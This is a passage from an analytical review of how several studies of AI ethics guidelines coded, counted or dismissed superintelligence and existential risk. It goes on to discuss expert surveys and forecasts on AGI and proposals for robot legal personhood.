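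Principle 17 is listed under "Ethics and Values", not "Longer-term Issues", though the words "highly advanced" limit it to powerful systems. Ryan and Stahl's paraphrase applies it to AI systems in general, and the code name also omits the limit.

Asilomar Principle 23, which restricts who may develop superintelligence and for what purpose, is titled "Common Good", and "common good" is also one of the codes under beneficence. If the team took this code name from an Asilomar title as well, it would, surprisingly, have classified the restriction as beneficence. This is a guess, since the phrase is common and the team did not connect it with Asilomar, but the code would follow the same pattern as non-subversion.

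None of this would have changed the count of 60, because the Asilomar principles include a separate one titled "Safety" and the document would count under non-maleficence even without its last five principles.

### The limitations the team acknowledged

Jobin and colleagues listed several weaknesses of their study. Guidelines are "grey literature", published outside academic journals and not indexed in scholarly databases, so the search is hard to repeat exactly. Google adapts its results to the user, which the team tried to offset by searching widely. The choice of languages may have biased the collection towards English. Issuers may have published new guidelines after the search ended. Content analysis also depends on judgement, and the team wrote that two reviewers had coded independently to reduce subjective bias.

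That last assurance is weaker than it sounds because, according to the methods section, a single researcher did the first round of tagging and the second joined for the sorting. The second researcher would have worked from the first's tags, including any omissions and any passages tagged only as "risk". The team also did not report how often the two agreed.

The remaining limitations concern finding documents, and none of them concerns subjects that fade from view when a team merges codes.

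### The Council of Europe review

Ienca and Vayena repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), reviewing 116 documents for the Council of Europe's committee on AI, which was considering possible legal rules. They began with four existing collections, including their own 2019 list and the Harvard inventory, and also checked the websites of 45 leading AI companies. They added Spanish and Dutch to the languages covered. They left out intergovernmental and supranational bodies, the category in which the 2019 study had placed the EU expert group.

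The results were very similar to those from 2019. Non-maleficence appeared in 84 of 116 documents, or 72%, up from 71%. The share mentioning privacy rose from 56% to 64%, and no other principle's share changed by more than four percentage points.

Ienca and Vayena reported that all the ethically relevant codes they found fitted the eleven principles from 2019. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because they had decided beforehand to sort the codes into those eleven. They also used software to search the documents for the 2019 code words, translated where necessary, and counted a principle as present if there was a single match. Such a search cannot find subjects that are not named on the list. "Superintelligence" wasn't on it, so a guideline devoted entirely to superintelligence would have registered only through words such as "safety" or "harm". Ienca and Vayena used the software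 to compare regions, but did not make clear whether the overall counts came from it or from their manual coding.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena made small changes to the codes, adding "impartiality" to justice and "confidentiality" to privacy, and kept "non-subversion". They shortened the description of non-maleficence, removing "long-term social well-being" and the mention of arms races. Discrimination, violation of privacy, and bodily or psychological injury were still the most common harms. They still used "long-term" in the account of solidarity, where it referred to the effects of AI on jobs.

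The two researchers added human rights, which was not among the eleven principles, because the Council of Europe exists largely to protect them. They searched every document for references to human rights, then checked whether the issuer had called for their protection. They found such a call in 62 of the 116 documents. The same procedure would have worked for AGI or existential risk, with a handful of search terms and some reading, but the committee was interested in human rights.

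Ienca and Vayena also set out to identify principles that were rare or missing, so that gaps in the guidelines would not carry over into binding rules. They named sustainability, dignity and solidarity, all of which were already among the eleven. Their list of limitations closely follows the one from 2019 and repeats the claim that inductive coding had reduced subjective bias, although this time they had fixed the categories before they began.

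## The Berkman Klein map: one code for all long-term effects

Unlike Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard had a label for the long term. Their map, published in January 2020, includes "Consideration of long term effects" among its 47 principles, and they found it in 12 of their 36 documents (33%). That figure can't serve as a count of guidelines that address advanced AI, because the team applied the label to passages with very little in common.

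### Which documents, and which pages

Jobin and colleagues tried to collect every guideline they could find and read, whereas the Harvard team chose prominent documents from different kinds of issuer. In June 2019, the Berkman Klein Center described its collection, then 32 documents, as ranging from technology companies' rules for their own products to statements by broad coalitions and national AI strategies that included ethical principles. The researchers recorded up to 80 data points for each document, including its issuer, date, intended audience and geographical scope. They also noted whether the issuer referred to human rights, and just under half did.

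The 33% describes only this sample, in which each document accounts for almost three percentage points. It does not mean that a third of all AI guidelines discuss long-term effects.

The team also defined a principle as a statement about how people ought to develop, use or govern AI, which excluded descriptions of risks and benefits. Where an issuer had placed its principles inside a longer report, the researchers read only the pages that stated them. That makes sense for a side-by-side comparison, since a company's one-page list contains nothing comparable to a government's survey of a whole field.

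But the rule does not affect all subjects equally. An issuer that cares about privacy will usually write a principle about it, whereas issuers that were unsure what to think about superintelligence tended to describe it but leave it out of their principles. The White House committee and the EU expert group both did this, so the rule excludes their passages on the subject even though their documents are among the 36. The White House report, for instance, could receive the long-term code only for something in its recommendations.

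### Forty-seven principles, settled early

The researchers began coding inductively, drawing their list of principles from the documents. They settled the list after about twenty documents, most of them from the United States and the European Union, and then kept it fixed because their chart depended on it. If they had added a principle at the thirtieth document, they would have had to recheck the first twenty-nine for it.

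The June 2019 draft already had the eight themes. The Berkman Klein Center invited comments on it through an online form, and the team later added four documents, but Fjeld and colleagues published the same eight themes in January 2020. The Beijing principles came out less than two weeks before the draft, so they can hardly have shaped the list. The coders would have had to fit Beijing's sentence on AGI and superintelligence into themes drawn from earlier, mostly Western documents.

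| Theme | Share of the 36 documents | Number of principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | 6 | prevention of bias, equality |
| Privacy | 97% | 8 | consent, right to erasure |
| Accountability | 97% | 10 | impact assessments, environmental responsibility |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | 8 | explainability, regular reporting |
| Safety and security | 81% | 4 | safety, predictability |
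| Professional responsibility | 78% | 5 | responsible design, consideration of long term effects |
| Human control of technology | 69% | 3 | human review of automated decisions |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | 3 | access to technology |

A document counts towards a theme if it contains any one of the theme's principles. This helps explain why fairness reached 100%, while Jobin and colleagues found no principle that appeared in all 84 of their documents. A theme's percentage therefore doesn't show how common each of its principles is. For example, 16 of the 28 documents counted under professional responsibility do not have the long-term code.

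Fjeld recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's Q&A hoping the project would answer two questions: how similar were the documents, and "what were the big outliers?" The map answers the first question much better. It can show an unusual omission, such as an issuer leaving out privacy, but it records an unusual concern only under the nearest of the 47 principles.

### Why professional responsibility?

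The long-term code belongs to the same theme as multistakeholder collaboration (64% of documents), responsible design (44%), accuracy (19%) and scientific integrity (6%). The theme covers the conduct of the people who build and deploy AI. Fjeld and colleagues treated long-term effects as something a conscientious professional considers when designing and deploying a system.

Professional responsibility is a sensible heading for an engineer's questions about how a product will affect its users over ten years, but it fits the passages on advanced AI less well. The Beijing AI Principles list long-term planning under governance rather than research and development. Asilomar's Principle 23 restricts why anyone may develop superintelligence, and rules out developing it to serve a single state. Individual engineers could not satisfy that principle through their own care if their government wanted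 superintelligence for its own benefit.

The team sorted these passages by who ought to act, though even on that basis they fit their category only loosely. If the team had sorted them by the kind of danger, the obvious category would have been "safety and security", where a reader interested in catastrophic risk would probably look first.

### Four passages under one label

Fjeld and colleagues defined the code as attention to the likely effects of an AI technology, particularly effects in the distant future. They illustrated it with four documents:

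- the German government's AI strategy, for the idea that AI is a global development and policymakers should think globally about it;
- Asilomar's Principle 23, for the idea that highly advanced AI should benefit all of humanity;
- the Montréal Declaration, for the need to anticipate future misuse;
- the Beijing principles, for research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

The German example is the strangest because "global" describes where effects occur, not how far in the future they are. For example, a policymaker could think globally about next year's export rules.

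Asilomar's Principle 23 concerns superintelligence, but the team picked out the part about shared benefits. The Future of Life Institute also calls for shared benefits in two other principles, neither of which concerns the distant future. Under Principle 14, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", and under Principle 15, the prosperity it creates should reach all of humanity. Superintelligence is what sets Principle 23 apart from these two, so describing it as a principle about sharing omits the reason for coding it as long-term.

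Principle 8 of Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has five clauses. The first calls for mechanisms that take account of "double use", meaning that the same research can help or harm. Under the second, it is prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when its misuse would endanger public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". The other three cover testing before a product goes on sale, the misuse of personal data, and the public sharing of errors and flaws.

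Almost all of this applied to systems on the market in 2018. The second clause also runs counter to the usual argument about existential risk, which is that even a small probability of extinction justifies precautions because the harm would be so large. The Montréal Declaration recommended restricting access when the harm was both serious and likely. On that clause alone, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would give no reason to withhold anything, although the principle's general call to anticipate bad consequences might.

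The declaration's fourth and tenth principles fit the team's definition better. The fourth requires AI development to be compatible with bonds of solidarity "among people and generations", and the tenth requires strong environmental sustainability. Both concern effects at least decades ahead. A coder interested in the distant future might have started with these principles and coded the clause on misuse under "safety and security".

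### Sorting the passages by what "long-term" means

These examples differ widely on the four scales that Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguished. Two of the scales, capabilities (how advanced the AI is) and impacts (when its effects come), are possible meanings of "long-term". The other two, certainty and extremity, are more like reasons for choosing a subject. Some researchers prefer problems they can already observe, while others will accept a good deal of speculation if the stakes are high enough.

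| Passage | What Fjeld and colleagues took from it | Which sense of "long-term" it fits |
|---|---|---|
| German AI strategy | Thinking globally | None clearly; extremity, if the number of countries affected counts |
| Asilomar, Principle 23 | Benefit to all of humanity | Capabilities, because of the word "superintelligence" |
| Montréal Declaration, Principle 8 | Anticipating misuse | Impacts, though mostly near ones |
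| Beijing principles, "Long-term Planning" | Research on risks of AGI and superintelligence | Capabilities; also the uncertain end of certainty, since the risks are "potential" |

Two of the four passages are about much more capable AI, and none names an extreme harm. The team's own definition is based on distant effects, and Beijing's second sentence fits it best, because it expresses the hope that AI will "always be beneficial to society and nature".

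Prunkl and Whittlestone found that some specialists, like the Harvard team, mixed timing with capability, even within a single definition. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those that society was already grappling with, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. The first half of that definition depends on timing and the second on what AI can do, so an issue that present-day AI will cause in 2050 fits neither.

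One could defend the code as a cluster of loosely related concerns that tend to occur together. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that "long-term" works this way in ordinary use, suggesting advanced AI, far-off arrival, large scale and lasting consequences all at once. But they object that people who think in two clusters overlook whatever falls between them. They were particularly concerned about the lasting effects of present systems, such as how data-hungry applications are changing what people expect to keep private. The Harvard map has the same problem. A guideline on concerns about privacy norms over several decades would most naturally count under privacy, where nothing would distinguish it from a guideline on consent forms.

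Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended that researchers state which sense of "long-term" they mean, and treat both capabilities and impacts as matters of degree. An inventory that followed this advice would need at least two codes, one for much more capable AI and one for distant effects. The Berkman Klein researchers could have applied both codes to any sentence that covered both subjects.

### Which documents accept an existential risk?

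Fjeld and colleagues did notice the most dramatic material under the code, writing that "these documents" accept that AI could pose a catastrophic or even existential risk. The plural suggests several issuers, but the notes to the passage cite only the Beijing principles.

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* are a weak source for the claim, since they never indicate how bad the "potential risks" might be. Readers who already believe that superintelligence could end human history will take the phrase to include extinction, while others may think of unemployment or of errors in a very powerful medical system.

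Asilomar's Principle 21, which explicitly mentions existential risks, would have been a much better source. Fjeld and colleagues included the Asilomar principles in their collection but cited Principle 23 under this code instead. Their claim is therefore true of at least one document, though not of the one in the notes.

A second example is harder to find. The 36 also include principles issued by Smart Dubai, the office then in charge of the city's digital services. According to *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, a later summary from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, one of these principles calls for a plan "for a future in which AI systems become increasingly intelligent". This is long-term in the capabilities sense, and more direct than anything in the Montréal Declaration, but as summarised it mentions no catastrophe, and "increasingly intelligent" might just mean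 that the systems get better.

The White House committee mentioned extinction only as something other people feared. A coder could say the committee acknowledged the possibility, but "accept" is a stronger word, and the passage was outside the recommendations. The EU expert group came closer with its reference to "black swans", but that was also outside its principles. The edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* that the team used no longer had the chapter on AGI. In the Montréal Declaration, Université de Montréal asked politicians to anticipate "the serious risks presented by AI development". The dangers in the preamble are serious (lower living standards, disrupted work, political influence and damage to ecosystems), but they don't include extinction.

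So Asilomar qualifies, and Beijing does on a generous reading. Others among the 12 documents may contain something similar, but the passages that Fjeld and colleagues cite do not show it. Their 33% does not measure the share of issuers who took existential risk seriously.

### The Singularity in the introduction

Advanced AI appears in one other part of the map, the account of "human control of technology." Fjeld and colleagues opened that account with prominent Silicon Valley figures' fears about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer follow or direct what happens. They presented these fears, along with science fiction, as part of the reason governments and companies care about control.

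The three principles within the theme address more ordinary concerns. One is human review of automated decisions, and another is the ability to opt out of them. Both would help a person whose loan application was rejected by software, but they would be of little use against a system that had escaped its operators, since a person can't opt out of that. The third is a general principle that covers all other statements about human control.

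That general principle is broad enough to fit both Asilomar's Principle 16, under which humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and the demand in Dubai's principles, as ITU summarises them, for systems that are "controllable by humans". It also fits the engineers' invented sentence about AI that escapes human control. A coder could reasonably give that sentence the control code, the long-term code or both. If the coder chose only the control code, a guideline with a plain warning about superintelligence would raise the figure for human control and leave the 33% unchanged.

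Asilomar's Principle 22, on self-improving AI, demands "strict safety and control measures," so a coder could reasonably put it, too, under safety or human control instead of professional responsibility. The long-term code may therefore miss some passages on advanced AI, and it also includes some that are unrelated to it.

### A partial and subjective scheme

Fjeld and colleagues call their scheme partial and subjective, and another team could have built different themes from the same documents. That is a fair defence of the map as a whole, which was meant to find what prominent documents had in common. Moving a few passages from one code to another would hardly change the result for privacy or fairness, which nearly every issuer mentioned. It matters more for a code with only 12 documents. If a stricter coder had removed the German strategy and the Montréal Declaration, for instance, the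 figure would have dropped from 33% to 28%.

The environment also has no theme of its own, although few subjects in these documents are more clearly long-term. Fjeld and colleagues made "environmental responsibility" one of the ten principles under accountability and found it in few of the documents. Settling the list of themes early probably contributed to this, since a subject that was marginal in the first twenty documents had little chance of becoming a theme later. In the Montréal Declaration, the environment is one of ten principles, with separate clauses on energy use, electronic waste, damage to ecosystems and the duty of public and private bodies to combat waste. The map places all four under "environmental responsibility", which it lists with auditing requirements and the right to appeal.

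## Hagendorff's review: general AI as a justified omission

Jobin and colleagues and the Harvard team never explained how they handled the passages on advanced AI. Hagendorff wrote in the published review that the guidelines do not discuss AGI and could justifiably leave it out because it is "purely speculative". This argument is explicit, so it is easier to check than a merged code, and several parts of it are wrong.

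### Twenty-two guidelines, twenty-two rows

Hagendorff searched Google, Google Scholar and four research databases for six phrases, such as "AI ethics" and "AI guidelines". He followed every link in the first 25 results, then went through the references. He found three more documents in AlgorithmWatch's directory. He kept English-language texts from the previous five years that tried to cover AI ethics as a whole, and acknowledged that this skewed the sample towards Western countries.

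He also excluded documents with a purely national scope, including the House of Lords report and Smart Dubai's principles. But he made exceptions for texts from the EU, the US and China, because he considered them the three AI "superpowers". He excluded most company policies too, except for a few that media coverage had made well known, including those of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

As a result, of the three samples, only Hagendorff's contains all six documents with a passage on AGI, superintelligence or existential risk.

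The table lists 22 issues, and Hagendorff did not explain how he chose them. Privacy and fairness appear in the most guidelines, with 18 each, followed by accountability with 17. The bottom row covers "hidden costs" such as energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data, which only two guidelines discuss. So an issue could be listed even if few guidelines discussed it. Hagendorff cared about hidden costs and gave them a row, which lets readers see how neglected they are. AGI has no row and is discussed only in the prose.

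The one-paragraph threshold doesn't explain the missing row either, because Hagendorff waived it for very short documents and three of the six are under 800 words.

| Document | Length in words | Issues credited, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | 441 | 4 |
| Asilomar AI Principles | 646 | 12 |
| Beijing AI Principles | 766 | 13 |
| EU expert group's draft | 16,546 | 9 |
| White House report | 22,787 | 12 |
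| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design*, draft | 40,915 | 14 |

The OpenAI Charter has the lowest score in the sample. Hagendorff remarked that it "names only four points", including safety and the common good. The table has no row for AGI, so the Charter got no credit for its main subject, and it scored lower than Microsoft's 75-word list of keywords, which scored six.

### From a striking gap to a justified one

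Hagendorff's slides *Reflecting opportunities and risks* reproduce the table from his first preprint, of March 2019, which had 15 guidelines and 18 issues. By October 2019 he had expanded the table to 21 guidelines and 22 issues. The four new issues were legislation, research funding, certification and cultural differences, although three of the six new documents (the White House report, the Beijing principles and the OpenAI Charter) have passages on AGI. For the 2020 article he added the AI Now Institute's 2019 report and kept the same issues.

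The discussion of omissions changed much more between the October preprint and the article. In the preprint, Hagendorff called it "the most striking aspect" that none of the guidelines discussed the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats, since writers elsewhere had discussed both thoroughly. In the article, he considered the omission of AGI justified, but not the neglect of AI's political abuse and hidden costs.

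The journal received the manuscript on 1 October 2019 and accepted it on 21 January 2020, so the change probably came during peer review. Hagendorff gave no reason for the change. He also widened his factual claim from saying that the guidelines omit the dangers of AGI to saying that they omit AGI itself, which made the claim easier to refute.

The argument in the article runs in this order:

1. The guidelines do not discuss AGI.
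2. They can justifiably omit it, as they can machine consciousness, because such technologies are purely speculative.
3. Even so, significant parts of the AI community consider AGI and its dangers likely, so guidelines could cover the subject as a possible ban on certain lines of research.
4. The omission may be due to the guidelines' authors, who mostly came from computer science and not from philosophy. People without technical experience in AI express the fear of superintelligence more often, while "real" experts generally find the idea of strong AI, roughly the same thing as AGI, "rather absurd".

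### Did the guidelines leave AGI out?

The White House and IEEE passages are long enough to pass the paragraph test, and the Asilomar, Beijing and OpenAI texts are short enough to qualify for the exception. Asilomar's Principle 21, on existential risks, also contradicts the October wording.

Hagendorff might reply that AGI is a setting for ethical issues and not an issue itself, so OpenAI's promise to share the benefits of AGI belongs under "common good". This could explain the table, though the table also has a row for discussions of particular fields such as health and transport, which are also settings. Even then, the statement that the guidelines do not discuss AGI would still be wrong.

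The idea that guidelines omit AGI because their writers have technical backgrounds fits the sample badly. IEEE is an association of engineers, OpenAI builds AI, and an AI research institute led the release of the Beijing principles. If the idea were right, these guidelines should omit AGI, but they include it.

Another of Hagendorff's observations may explain more. He pointed out that the most common issues in his table are those for which engineers have built or could build technical fixes. Companies already offered software to detect bias, but nobody offered a comparable tool for controlling superintelligence. An organisation that wanted to promise only what it could deliver therefore had a reason to leave superintelligence out of its guidelines, whatever its staff believed about the risk.

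### What Calo wrote about the experts

Hagendorff cited the legal scholar Ryan Calo for the opinion of "real" experts. Calo (2017) did argue, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that AI poses no existential threat in the foreseeable future. He also thought the mainstream AI community agreed with him, putting machines able to form an intent to harm "hundreds of years away". But he never called the idea of strong AI absurd, and he was more careful than Hagendorff about who holds which view.

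Calo wrote that "some say" the lack of any path to human-level AI explains why warnings come almost exclusively from people who have not worked in the field, such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom. His footnote cites a news interview with one roboticist, Rodney Brooks. In his review, Hagendorff restated the claim as a general fact about experts.

Hagendorff also left out Calo's exceptions. Calo named Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, as one of a "handful" of AI experts who had voiced the worry. He also said he had attended several events where established computer scientists expressed some version of it. He concluded that even a remote chance of catastrophe might deserve some attention.

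### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Hagendorff cited a survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for the claim that much of the AI community takes AGI seriously. Müller and Bostrom sent an online questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the term "AGI", which they thought would associate the survey with one camp, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such AI. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

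| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

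Hagendorff was partly right about the pattern. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, both technical groups, rated existential catastrophe about a third as likely as participants at the AGI conferences did. Müller and Bostrom noticed the same gap and described it as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. These labels are misleading because, as they themselves report, the vast majority of the AGI conference participants did technical work. That group differed from the others in its belief in AGI as a research goal.

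The most-cited authors did not treat the idea as absurd. Half of those who answered expected at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2050, and on average they put the chance of existential catastrophe, if such AI arrived, at about one in twelve. Hagendorff's article cites this survey within a few lines of the remark about absurdity, and the two are hard to reconcile.

The survey has serious weaknesses. The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, which skews the overall figures towards the views of enthusiasts, and Müller and Bostrom recruited two of the groups from events they had organised or hosted. Sceptics may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire" and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. To test for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied. They got three answers,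 which did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates but were too few to settle much.

They also reported two earlier polls. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. So some technical experts feared a takeover decades before Musk or Hawking made the fear famous. By contrast, at a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

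### Should guidelines cover speculative risks?

Hagendorff's excuse for the omission could hold even if he is wrong about what experts expect. If many of them do expect AGI, one could still argue that guidelines for today's developers shouldn't cover it.

Calo thought the best argument against dwelling on an AI apocalypse was that policymakers have limited attention, and any time they give to superintelligence is time they don't give to biased software or lost jobs. He also doubted the danger itself. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys the Earth for raw materials. Calo thought it unlikely that a machine would be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. People who take the scenario seriously dispute this, because they think skill at reaching a goal implies nothing about whether the goal is sensible.

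A more recent objection concerns the quality of the literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched two academic databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. At least two of the three read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of the companies, infrastructure and politics that any future AI would depend on. Some papers assumed that machines will become conscious or will develop motives once aware of their own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, and that writers begin by supposing one might happen and end up treating it as something regulators must act on now. They want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how people build and use AI today.

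This is a fair criticism of papers that rely on machine consciousness, but it applies less to the guidelines. The IEEE draft and Asilomar's Principle 22 concern systems that become very capable and behave in ways their designers did not intend, which does not require consciousness. Bareis and colleagues also looked only at peer-reviewed articles, though they describe the debate as dominated by books, blogs and commentaries. Weak arguments in 81 papers are a reason to distrust those papers, but they do not show that the risk is small.

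The case for including speculative risks rests first on timing. Hagendorff's proposed use for the subject, a ban on some lines of research, works only if it comes before the research succeeds, when AGI is bound to look speculative. Hagendorff's slides refer to the general form of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can steer a technology most easily while it is new and they know least about its effects. If guidelines waited until a technology stopped being speculative, they would miss the period in which they could do the most. Campaigners have since taken up the idea of a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction would require global coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

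Being speculative is also a matter of degree. Nine of the 22 guidelines discuss the future of employment, and Hagendorff did not suggest leaving that topic out, although it also relied on contested forecasts.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the dispute to two groups, which he calls presentists and futurists. Many futurists start from the ethical principle that all lives count equally, including future ones, and there could be far more people in the future than there are now. So they look for whatever might affect those people most, and AI is one candidate alongside nuclear war and climate change. Presentists focus on existing AI systems, which AI researchers do partly to protect their professional reputation. After the field's early promises of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow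 problems, and one historian wrote that they avoided grander ones for fear of "losing our respectability".

If that is right, the silence of technical experts is weak evidence about the danger. Researchers might avoid the subject because they think the concern is unfounded, or because talking about it would harm their careers.

Baum, who works at an institute that studies global catastrophes, proposed that both groups support measures that serve both purposes, such as research on making any AI more beneficial to society and a professional norm of caring about social effects. He expected such work often to emphasise near-term AI, since most researchers and politicians care more about it. A guideline could easily follow this advice, because a requirement that operators be able to shut a system down applies to both a faulty delivery robot and a superintelligence.

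### Expert opinion and AI capability in 2026

Surveys since 2020 make it much harder to call AGI purely speculative. The most widely used is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with high estimates pulled up the average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the survey's median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

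Part of that 13-year shift could come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. Question wording also changes the answers a great deal, and researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more willing to reply.

No newer survey has replaced this one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses it to represent researchers' views. The paper compares the researchers' answers with those of 241 language models, but the models were trained on human writing, so their estimates add little independent evidence.

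The best recent figures come from a standing panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), using answers from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expected date is 2050. The demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

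The institute published the next round as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It covered catastrophes, defined as events in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the probability that AI causes one by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Catastrophe is a lower bar than extinction, so these figures aren't directly comparable to the 5% from 2023.

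Hagendorff's contrast between worried amateurs and calm experts no longer describes the field, because some technical experts now voice the fear in public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people are not a representative sample. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* made a similar point about polls at safety events, which people who call themselves AI ethicists are unlikely to attend. The spread between the estimates also suggests that nobody has a reliable method.

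AI capability has advanced faster than many experts expected. In the spring survey, the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability on a benchmark from the evaluator METR, measured in hours of human work. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

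The surprise was clearer in mathematics. In 2025, a quarter of surveyed experts thought AI had only about a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). The panel had given its median date of 2050 for AGI four months earlier.

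## Machines as moral agents in the guidelines and the inventories

Hagendorff thought guidelines could justifiably leave out two subjects, AGI and machine consciousness, and he reported that none of his 22 documents mentioned the second. Yet several issuers of guidelines did take positions on what a machine is, and on whether it could owe compensation, take blame, obey a code of conduct or suffer. Most of them did so because they wanted to settle who pays, or who takes the blame, when a robot hurts somebody.

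### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament, concerned about compensation for people injured by robots, voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for civil-law rules on robotics. Someone injured by a machine normally has to show that the product was defective or that a person was careless. A robot that keeps learning after it is sold may injure someone even though the factory built it properly and the owner used it as instructed.

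The Parliament listed several remedies for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last remedy on the list was a new legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

"Responsible" here means liable to pay. A robot with a fund in its name could pay damages without understanding what it had done, much as a company does. In the same resolution, the Parliament stated that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The famous proposal was therefore tentative, and it implied nothing about whether machines are moral agents.

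In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission against giving robots legal personality. They thought the Parliament had overrated even the most advanced robots. They also objected that no existing model of legal personality fits a machine, because a status based on that of a human being would bring human rights with it, and one based on that of a company presupposes people who direct the company.

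The opponents of legal personality for AI won. In June 2019 the EU's expert group on AI urged lawmakers not to create legal personality for AI systems or robots, in policy recommendations separate from its ethics guidelines. It saw a "significant moral hazard", since a manufacturer that can shift liability to its robot has less reason to be careful. In October 2020 the Parliament itself asked that any new liability law start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. UNESCO's member states took the same position in their 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

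### Robots as tools

The view that prevailed had appeared several years earlier in *Principles for designers, builders and users of robots* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2011). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder, had helped bring together computer scientists, philosophers, a lawyer, the head of a robotics firm and other experts to write rules for robotics. The paper sets out the rules in a semi-legal version and a looser one for general readers.

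The rules are for people, as the title indicates. The British group thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are addressed to robots, were the wrong model for real machines. The group's second rule makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents. Its fifth requires that anyone be able to find out who is legally responsible for a given robot. In the commentary, the group added that a robot is a tool and is never legally responsible for anything.

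Trade unions adopted this position. UNI Global Union's *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) offered unions and shop stewards "a set of concrete demands" on AI at work. One principle requires that machines keep the legal status of tools, and that legal persons retain control of them and responsibility for them at all times. Another is headed "Ban the attribution of responsibility to robots" in the union's summary, *Ethical artificial intelligence*. Under that heading, the union asks that robots comply with existing law "as far as is practicable", a phrase from the second British rule, and it credits the British group in the full version. The ban would prevent an employer who dismisses people on the advice of software from blaming the software.

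In its September 2017 report on robotics ethics, COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, also kept responsibility with people, but considered more closely which people should bear it. For robots that learn, it suggested that designers, programmers, manufacturers, sellers and users might share responsibility. It attributed dignity only to human beings.

The firmest statement came in March 2018 from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The group objected even to calling machines "autonomous", because in the word's original ethical sense only human beings are autonomous. It concluded that moral responsibility, in whatever sense, cannot be shifted onto a technology. This was a claim about what machines are, whereas the British rules can be read as a decision about how to run a legal system.

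### "Just like humans"

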